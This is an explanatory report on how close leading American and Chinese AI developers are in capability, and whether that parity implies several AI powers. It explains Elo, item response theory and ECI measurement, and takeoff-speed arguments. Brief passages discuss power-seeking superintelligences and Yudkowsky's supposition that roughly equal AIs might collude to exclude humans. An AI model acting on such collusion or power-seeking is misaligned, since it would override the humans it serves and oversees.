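# Near-parity among leading general AI models and what it implies for a world of several AI powers

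## Two reasons to expect several AI powers: specialization and parity

AI models are near parity when the best models from several developers are no more than months of progress apart on some stated measure. A handful of companies in the United States and China reached something like this between 2024 and 2026. Near-parity bears on the older question of whether advanced AI will leave one actor or several in control of the world's future. There are two reasons to expect several. Different AI systems may turn out to be good at different things, in which case they will need one another, or the leaders may be too close together for any of them to dominate the rest. People often confuse these reasons, but closeness could preserve several powers even if every system had exactly the same skills.

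### The models and their builders

A general-purpose model is a large neural network that a developer trains on an enormous body of text, code and images, and then trains further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, the same model can translate a contract, find the bug in a program and work through a physics problem. With a browser or a command line, it can also work alone for hours. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, so models lose the label quickly. "General-purpose" is a weaker term than "artificial general intelligence". In the RAND research organization's report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the latter for systems that match or beat people at most of the work an economy pays for,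 in many different fields.

Few companies build these models in the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three that began with models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and several technology giants that came to them later, most notably Google, but also Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Gul regards the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has far more developers, with dozens of firms making competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI is another specialist developer, while Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are giants with their own model families. Even the food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. American labs mostly keep their models proprietary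 and sell access to them, while Chinese developers are a major source of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Gul, much of the commentary is about whether the American lead is weeks or months.

### One power or several

A *pole* is an actor strong enough that no other can simply overrule it. The outcome after advanced AI arrives is *unipolar* if a single pole prevails and *multipolar* if several persist. Most of the other vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 17*, a summary from the researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, describes Bostrom's multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. This may happen on its own, or people may bring it about deliberately for safety.

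The economist Robin Hanson describes, but doubts, a scenario that would produce one dominant AI power instead of several. In a passage that appears in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), one AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. They find a big innovation in AI software architecture, apply it to their own system, and pull away from everyone else before anyone can react.

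How plausible that is depends a good deal on *takeoff speed*, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom's categories, as *Superintelligence 6* reports them, are slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The underlying model is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so when it is higher, the same amount of work produces less improvement. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise steeply after "crossover", the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and so thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. Grace laid out the argument in ten steps and did not think it held. The step Grace found most controversial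 says that if the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is high before crossover, then either growth will be explosive or crossover is near. More than a decade after Bostrom's book, Sarma and colleagues still treat the speed of capability gain as one of the main cruxes of disagreement among experts.

Takeoff speed affects whether there will be one AI power or several because it determines how much of takeoff the leader goes through alone. A leader with a six-month head start would finish a three-day takeoff before the follower began, but in a thirty-year takeoff the follower would be alongside it for all but the first six months.

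The leader might then have a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines this more precisely as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. Whether an advantage is decisive therefore depends on the opponents. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Likewise, no fixed level of AI ability is decisive, and a power with a superhuman AI strategist may have no advantage if all its rivals have one too.

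Some philosophers think the number of AI powers matters for human survival. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligence has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single winner would probably not share them, but in a large population about a tenth would, and those could bargain and form coalitions on humanity's behalf. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome, though they grant that lasting conflict among superintelligences could kill human bystanders. The case for preferring it is much weaker if one expects a lot of war.

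### The argument from specialization

Hanson is perhaps the most vocal proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. He gives his reasons in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts he exchanged with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2008. Hanson separates a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modular ones. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers keep to common standards so that they can share it, the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly. But each project would owe most of its progress to the others, and one that started from scratch on its own would fall behind. Hanson's example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use its tools to build better tools. Despite this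 large head start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson's explanation is that effective tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler reached a related view by looking at how developers build and use AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that general intelligence will take the form of many AI services, each focused on a task, including the task of developing new services. A language translation service, for example, might benefit from deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but it would use all its computation to translate. Learning algorithms may be fully general, but limits of time, information and resources prevent any one system from being competent at everything. Drexler also describes improvement as coming from the whole distributed system rather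 than from one agent rewriting itself.

Frontier models don't fit this picture well. The same model translates, summarizes, writes code and answers medical questions, and a developer who wants a specialist usually starts from a general model and tunes it. Today's developers have come much closer than Hanson expected to getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, an idea he called "pure fantasy". When each of five companies has a model that does nearly everything, none of them needs to buy much from the others.

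Drexler's thesis survives this better than Hanson's, since a general model can still fill many narrow roles, but it was never really about the number of powers. One company could own the entire catalog of services. Drexler argues in his report that automated research and development is compatible with either strong or weak centralization.

Some specialization remains. ByteDance's Seedance is among the most capable video generators, and Gul suggests that China may end up with many firms that each beat their American counterparts at something different. Trade can benefit both parties even when one is better at everything, so long as that party's capacity is scarce. But a firm can be a useful trading partner and still be far from an AI power, as when it sells excellent video tools to a rival that could overrule it.

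### The argument from parity

Hanson's case rested on more than specialization. One of the 2008 posts lists fifteen factors that affect how far the best firm in a market outdoes the rest. Two of them involve specialization, since firms may settle into different niches and may need inputs from each other. Information leaks and shared standards narrow the gaps even where every firm makes the same product, because competitors can see what the best firm is doing and copy it. Hanson thought leakier information was the main reason farming and industry spread across many societies, whereas the first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other.

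Take away the niches and an argument from parity is left:

1. Several developers have models of similar general ability.
2. The causes of this similarity will persist.
3. They will persist through the period when AI speeds up AI research.
4. Leads that stay small do not give one actor dominance.

Therefore, several AI powers will remain.

None of these four premises involves specialization. Five developers with identical models and nothing to sell one another could satisfy them all. Evidence that the leading models are close substitutes therefore weakens the argument from specialization but not the argument from parity, so the section "Whether the leading models are interchangeable" matters for choosing between them.

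Premise 1 is about the present, and "How the gap between two models is measured" and "How the leading developers converged, and where they stand" test it by measurement. Premise 2 is that the similarity is not an accident of timing. Someone could accept premise 1 and reject premise 2 by supposing that three or four companies just happen to be level as they overtake one another. If leaks, common methods and shared suppliers produce the similarity, it should last about as long as they do. "What lets followers catch up" examines those causes.

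Most of the dispute is over premise 3. Yudkowsky agreed with the factors on Hanson's list and added others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A better AI model, unlike a better lawnmower, may well help to design its successor, and the company that has it first gets that help first. The forces that normally keep the leaders close together might then be too slow to matter. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI accelerates AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability, and they want labs to monitor it in standardized ways. This premise is discussed further in "What parity today says about the number of AI powers later" and "What faster AI progress does to a lead".

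Takahashi offers a reason to believe premise 4. To dominate rivals, an agent must predict what they will do, and the computation needed for many such problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. If predicting *n* variables takes 2^*n* operations, doubling an agent's computing power lets it predict one more variable, and multiplying that power by a thousand adds about ten. A slight edge in computing power therefore gives almost no edge in prediction, and a secure advantage would take orders of magnitude more computing power. But Takahashi allows that an agent might by luck gain something close to a decisive advantage and lock it in before the others catch up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more worried about small leads, because in their model the outcome also depends on how long an attack and a defense take to prepare. The section "When a lead becomes dominance, and how rivals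 respond" discusses premise 4.

The argument also moves from parity among models to parity among the actors that develop them. Two developers with equally good models may differ enormously in chips, money, customers and allies in government, and one of them might become dominant through those advantages. Parity among models rules out dominance through a better model, but the conclusion that there will be several AI powers follows only if other advantages can't lead to dominance either, or if the actors are roughly equal in them.

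### Companies, states and AI systems

Whether the conclusion is true also depends on whether one counts companies or states. Suppose three American companies have equally capable models, well ahead of everyone else's, and the US government can order each company to hand over its model or stop work. Counting companies gives three powers, since none can overrule the other two. But the government can overrule all three, so strictly speaking none of them is a pole, and counting states gives one power.

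The discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) gives a historical example of the same point. A reader suggested that the United States might have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the world. Another doubted it, given what the Soviet Union had already survived in 1941 and 1942. Grace replied that the country could perhaps have done so, but that any small group involved in the project would have found it hard to do the same. Her reply implies that an advantage can be decisive for a state without being decisive for the laboratory that created it.

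The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI affects the number of corporate poles but hardly affects the number of state poles. The number of state poles depends on the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model, and on each government's hold over its own developers. Gul's contrast between three American champions and a Chinese swarm is about corporate structure. At the level of states, Gul treats the swarm as a single asset that keeps China at the frontier even if one or two of its companies make serious mistakes.

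A third option is to count AI systems, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do. Their poles are strategic, power-seeking AIs that pursue their own goals autonomously, whoever built them. This count can be lower or higher than the other two. If ten governments ran copies of one open-weight model and the copies acted together, there would be ten states but arguably only one AI power. Conversely, one company might build several systems with conflicting goals.

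Having several AI systems also does not guarantee that people will hold any of the centers of power. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans, and that roughly equal AIs could agree to exclude humans. Hanson answered that the AIs would depend on shared institutions, such as property rights, to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to risk those institutions by exterminating one class of owners.

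## How the gap between two models is measured

The argument from parity starts from the claim that several developers have models of similar general ability. Analysts can't observe general ability directly, so they infer it from people's votes or from test results, and their estimates for the same model sometimes differ widely. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own published results implied a gap of about two months.

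### Blind votes and Elo scores

The best-known ranking by votes comes from Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to apply one grading standard.

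Arena turns the votes into ratings with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena's *FAQ* likens to the Elo ratings of chess players. The method picks the ratings that make the votes people actually cast most probable. On the Elo scale, if model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings. Models with equal ratings each win half the votes, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64 percent, and a model with a 400-point lead wins 91 percent, or odds of ten to one.

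Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, uses these ratings to compare the United States and China. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. With a 39-point gap, voters would choose the American model in about 56% of comparisons, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) is 0.556.

People usually quote this gap as 2.7 percent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Chiang and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every model's score leaves every predicted vote unchanged. If Arena added 1,000 points to all its ratings, the same two models would be 1.6 percent apart, and if it subtracted 1,000 they would be 8.4 percent apart. A worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the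 release of Arena's ranking software, gives the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 a rating of 1,074, while Stanford HAI gives the original R1 1,400 points from the public leaderboard. This difference is not evidence that the update made R1 worse. The AI Index gives two percentages for a single gap. The best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight one appears as 3.3 percent in the chapter's highlights and 3.4 percent in its text, apparently because one calculation divides by the higher score and the other by the lower.

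The win rate is meaningful, but it depends on which questions visitors happen to ask. Suppose two models answer 80 percent of those questions equally well, so that votes split evenly, and the stronger model wins every vote on the other 20 percent. Its overall win rate is 60 percent, a lead of only 70 Elo points. By the same arithmetic, a 39-point lead would result if the leader won every vote on about 11 percent of questions and the models were equal on the rest. Two models with a small Elo gap can therefore differ greatly in ability on hard problems.

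Arena's ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026 suggests that people judging chat answers hardly noticed nine months of progress at Anthropic. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 both had 1,503 points. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, and Fable 5.2 was new to the list. On Arena's separate board for agents, where models carry out tasks with tools, Fable 5.2 came first with a net improvement of 27 percent on Arena's measure, against 19 percent for the runner-up. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the chat ranking with 1,527 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,488, so the gap between the two countries was still 39 points.

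Arena voters became harder to please, at least earlier on, but this seems not to distort the rankings much. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and it rose even for the same voter judging the same pair. But in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Elo scores depend on voters' preferences between models, which this share measures.

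Developers can also influence the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), as reported by Stanford HAI, argues that a company able to test several variants of a model privately can publish only the one that scored highest. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a margin of error of ten points either way. The highest-rated one will look about eight points better than it is. Training on the kind of conversations that Arena collects can also raise a model's rating, and some developers have had more of that data than others.

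### Test results and item response theory

The alternative is to give models tasks with right answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, and hundreds exist. Averaging a model's scores works badly because developers and evaluators rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, and 60 percent on a hard one may be more impressive than 90 percent on an easy one. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

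CAISI uses the simplest version. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is Arena's formula with a task in place of the opposing model. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. The input is a table of which attempts succeeded, with a row for each model and a column for each task. A fitting program adjusts all the abilities and difficulties at once until the predicted probabilities match the table as closely as possible. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability, θ. Models given different tests can still be placed on the same scale if enough other models were given both.

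The odds that a model solves a task, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). For two models on the same task, δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds is the same for every task in the set. A constant ratio makes the result easy to state, but it is a strong assumption because it rules out a model that is relatively better at mathematics than at programming.

For the May 2026 chart, CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reported them on an Elo-like scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5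 should therefore solve a task 93 percent of the time if V4 solves it half the time, and about 43 percent of the time if V4 solves it 5 percent of the time. These points aren't comparable with Arena's, which measure the odds of winning a vote.

Nine benchmarks lie behind the comparison of these three models.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
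| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 scores within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests, and nearly all of its deficit comes from the other three. The widest gap in software is on PortBench, a private test written by CAISI in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. V4 beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests.

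These mathematics tests can't show whether V4 had caught up in mathematics, because they use high-school competition problems and every model in the table gets at least 92 percent. Near the top of a test, small differences in score can reflect large differences in ability. Going from 96 to 99 percent multiplies the odds of success by about four, and so does going from 44 to 78 percent, V4's deficit on PortBench. But SMT 2025 has only 58 problems, so three percentage points amount to less than two of them and could easily be luck. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 98 percent on the same test and Anthropic's far stronger Mythos Preview scored 95 percent, while on PortBench they scored 42 and 80 percent. Asking for answers in a format that Z.ai recommended was enough to raise the mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent.

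Researchers call such a test saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own benchmarks and combines them into an Intelligence Index, dropped GPQA Diamond from the index in September for this reason. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes every benchmark as the product of an era. People write a benchmark to distinguish between current models, developers improve their models' scores until it no longer does, and everyone moves on to another. Anyone who keeps using an old benchmark will therefore see the gap close even if the models have not become more alike.

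The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, to get around this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which Google DeepMind paid for and two of its researchers helped develop. They work with a model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its result on each task, and the formula has an extra term:

score = σ(α(C − D))

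C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steep if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of capability. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Models that never took the same test are linked through other models that share tests with them, so an old model and a new one can be placed on one scale even if no single benchmark suits both.

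The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every C and D, or doubling them all and halving every α, leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. Epoch's published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method also assumes that a single number can sum up a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. They chose this assumption for simplicity and found that it predicted scores fairly well, though Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

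Stanford HAI and Epoch AI seem to contradict each other about which country has led, because one relies on votes and the other on tests. Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top of the rankings several times since early 2025, while Epoch AI writes that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Stanford HAI compares the two countries using Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points on Arena and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405. Those figures put R1 slightly behind, although elsewhere in the chapter Stanford HAI says that DeepSeek briefly passed the American models. The discrepancy matters little, because a model with a five-point lead wins only 50.7 percent of the votes and the order can flip by chance. On Epoch AI's ECI, which covers a wider range of tests, the best Chinese model has never been less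 than four months behind. Chinese models could therefore have led on Arena in the same weeks that they trailed on the ECI.

### From scores to months

Few people can tell how big a gap of eight ECI points is, so analysts convert gaps in score to gaps in time. The simplest way is to divide the score gap by the rate of progress. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. That puts all ten within a little over four months of each other (0.2 / 0.55 of a year).

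When the question is how far one developer trails another, there are two different times one might mean. A commentator who writes as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates them. The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now, and one can find it from past releases. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach the ability that the leader has now, which takes a forecast. Roughly,

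backward-looking gap = difference in score / leader's past rate of progress

forward-looking gap = difference in score / follower's future rate of progress

If both sides improve at the same steady rate, the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader passed the follower's present level, equals the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If a leader is six points ahead and has been gaining 18 points a year, the backward-looking gap is four months, but a follower gaining only 12 points a year needs six months to catch up to that level. The backward-looking gap also doesn't reflect the size of the leader's latest jump, because the date the leader passed the follower's present level stays the same even if its new model is twice as far ahead as anyone expected.

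For example, scaling01 used the first test results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, to compute an ECI of 155.5. No American model had exactly that score, because models come out at intervals. K3's score fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gave a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Smooth trend lines through each country's best models gave a gap of 6.1 months.

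To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 used Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with an estimated ECI of 161, as the target. The trend line for Chinese models as a group reaches that level in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The individual trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the announcement. Counting from K3's announcement in July gives roughly five to eight months, a closer measure of how long the follower still needs.

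These estimates are less precise than they look. The 90 percent interval for K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, a range that would take about three and a half months to cover at OpenAI's recent pace of 14.3 points a year. Mythos Preview had no official ECI, so its score is converted from a similar index that Anthropic publishes. The dates are also debatable. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and scaling01 thinks American labs were holding back other models in the summer of 2026. A lead of that kind doesn't show up in public releases, and it would belong to whoever could use the unreleased model for research.

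A gap measured in months can also shrink when progress speeds up, even if the difference in ability stays the same. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at eight ECI points, or four months, which implies that the frontier is advancing by about 24 points a year. At 14.3 points a year, the same eight-point gap would be nearly seven months.

### Why the estimates disagree

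A model can be very close to the frontier on one index and far from it on another. scaling01 estimated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index, but more than four months behind on the ECI. Similarly, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind using the Intelligence Index, whereas CAISI found a gap of eight months.

Some of the disagreement comes from developers choosing which tests to publish. DeepSeek's selection made V4 look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, found V4 closer to GPT-5. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test in the full set. Epoch AI tested K3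 on FrontierMath, its own difficult mathematics benchmark, and K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do because they want to appear right behind the leaders, but calls it naive to think this fully explains their success.

Selective reporting can't explain the small gaps on the Intelligence Index, because Artificial Analysis picks the tests itself. When it changed the tests, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Version 5 of the index, launched on 27 October 2026, puts 60 percent of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It added a private coding benchmark and a set of scientific research tasks for agents, and it replaced two older tests with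 harder versions. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 46. However, Moonshot hadn't yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models that anyone could download scored 32.

The individual results only partly support the obvious explanation, that Chinese developers had been training on public test questions or close imitations of them and that private questions exposed this. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 18 percentage points on the private coding test and by 27 on a private set of physics problems. But it trailed by 29 points on the new science tasks and by 31 on HLE-Diamond, a revised set of very hard exam questions, and going by the published weights, neither of those seems to belong to the private part of the index. The tests with wide gaps were all new or recently made harder. Chinese models may trail most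 on tasks that developers have not yet learned to train for, whether or not the questions are private. By contrast, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks that had already been in the index.

These newer tests probably deserve more weight than votes on everyday questions when judging how many AI powers there are. A lead would matter most if it let one side do AI research faster, and research consists largely of problems that nobody has trained a model on. The choice between votes and tests also changes the order among American companies. On version 5, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind the leader. Three weeks later, Arena's voters ranked Argon second and had no OpenAI model in their top ten.

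How much a model may think before answering can affect its score as much as the gap between countries does. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the new index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, a difference almost twice its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the highest setting cost ten times as much per task. CAISI controlled the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and gave every model the same simple software for using a computer. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, think such tests understate what all the models can do, because developers train them to work inside particular programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code. They argue that results like those on PortBench suggest AI can't yet move large programs between programming languages, even though developers had by then already converted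 Bun, a widely used programming tool, with changes to a million lines of code.

Their other objection is that the three benchmarks responsible for most of V4's deficit each have a weakness. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest statistically. Nobody outside the agency can check PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Using the ECI, Brand and Lambert put the gap since R1 at three to seven months. Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, thinks the open models are closer to the frontier than the benchmarks suggest, but Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

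CAISI also has an interest in the answer. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, and it announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, with warnings about risks to national security. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the news site The Decoder suspects the agency of a political agenda and notes that the gap on the Intelligence Index had been fairly steady while CAISI's was widening. The suspicion is reasonable, but version 5 of the index has since weakened the contrast, and CAISI's later results don't look like those of an agency determined to find a large gap. In July it judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months, and matched its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6.

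Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests and got the same match. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the institute found GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Britain is an American ally and not a neutral judge, but two governments using different tests got lags of four to eight months for these models. That is closer to the lag on the ECI than to the near-ties on Arena or the two months that DeepSeek's own results implied.

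## How the leading developers converged, and where they stand

For almost a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other company had a model as good. By October 2026, three American companies were within three points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the best Chinese models were around half a year behind them. The gap among the leading American developers narrowed more than the gap between the United States and China, and at a different time.

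Epoch AI uses ECI scores to estimate how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. It takes the best Chinese model on a given day, finds the newest American record-holder that this model equals or beats, and counts the time since the American model came out. Scores within one point count as equal. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored 139.7 when it came out on 20 January 2025. That was above OpenAI's o1-mini of 12 September 2024 but below o1 of 17 December, so R1's lag was a little over four months. The method tends to overstate lags because the Chinese model may be better than the American one it is matched with. The first American model to beat R1, o1, was only five weeks old when R1 came out. The same calculation works for an American company that trails the leader.

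The best score of each developer in Epoch AI's table, which has models up to early August 2026, shows both convergences.

| Developer | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126 | 143 | 155 | 162 |
| Anthropic | 121 | 134 | 150 | 162 |
| Google | 117 | 135 | 153 | 155 |
| xAI | – | 131 | 147 | 154 |
| Meta | 114 | 129 | 133 | 154 |
| Mistral (France) | 118 | 129 | 135 | 143 |
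| Best Chinese developer | 117 | 133 | 146 | 157 |

Most of the recent scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, and the older ones are less certain.

### From one leader to several, 2023 and 2024

GPT-4 scored 126.2. The nearest rival at the end of 2023 was Anthropic's Claude Instant, five points lower, and Google's best was nine points lower. OpenAI's lead lasted until 29 February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.5. A difference of 0.3 points is far too small to show that Claude 3 Opus was better than GPT-4.

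The lead then changed every few weeks. OpenAI retook it with a new GPT-4 Turbo in April and GPT-4o in May, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came close behind. Anthropic took the record in June with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130. In late July Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that scored 129, and Mistral released Mistral Large 2, which scored 127.5. For a few weeks that summer, five Western companies had models within three points of each other, the last time so many developers were that close.

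OpenAI pulled ahead of the cluster on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than six points, and the full o1 added another six in December. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. So a developer that was slow to adopt the method could fall behind quickly, as two of the five did.

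### The American leaders, 2025 and early 2026

OpenAI held the record until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, and took it back with o3 sixteen days later. OpenAI extended its lead with GPT-5 in August. Google retook the record with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and held it for 23 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI then held the record until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

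OpenAI held the record on the ECI for all but about five and a half of the 39 months between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, although these companies are commonly described as taking turns in the lead. The index may favor OpenAI somewhat, since Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general scores predicted.

Since 2023, the other developers' lag behind the leader has shrunk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was no better than a model OpenAI had released five months earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 cut the lag to seven weeks in November, and Claude Opus 4.6 was eight weeks behind in February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, was ten weeks behind. A customer who chose the third-best company in early 2026 got roughly what the best company had sold two or three months earlier.

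The American companies were closer still in users' votes. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within about 25 points of each other on Arena. A voter would have picked the first of these over the fourth about 54 percent of the time, and over the best Chinese model 56 percent of the time, so the gap between countries looked almost as small as the gap between American companies. The gap between countries was wider on the ECI, where Anthropic and Google trailed OpenAI by about two months that winter and the best Chinese model trailed it by more than seven.

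### Developers that fell back, and some that returned

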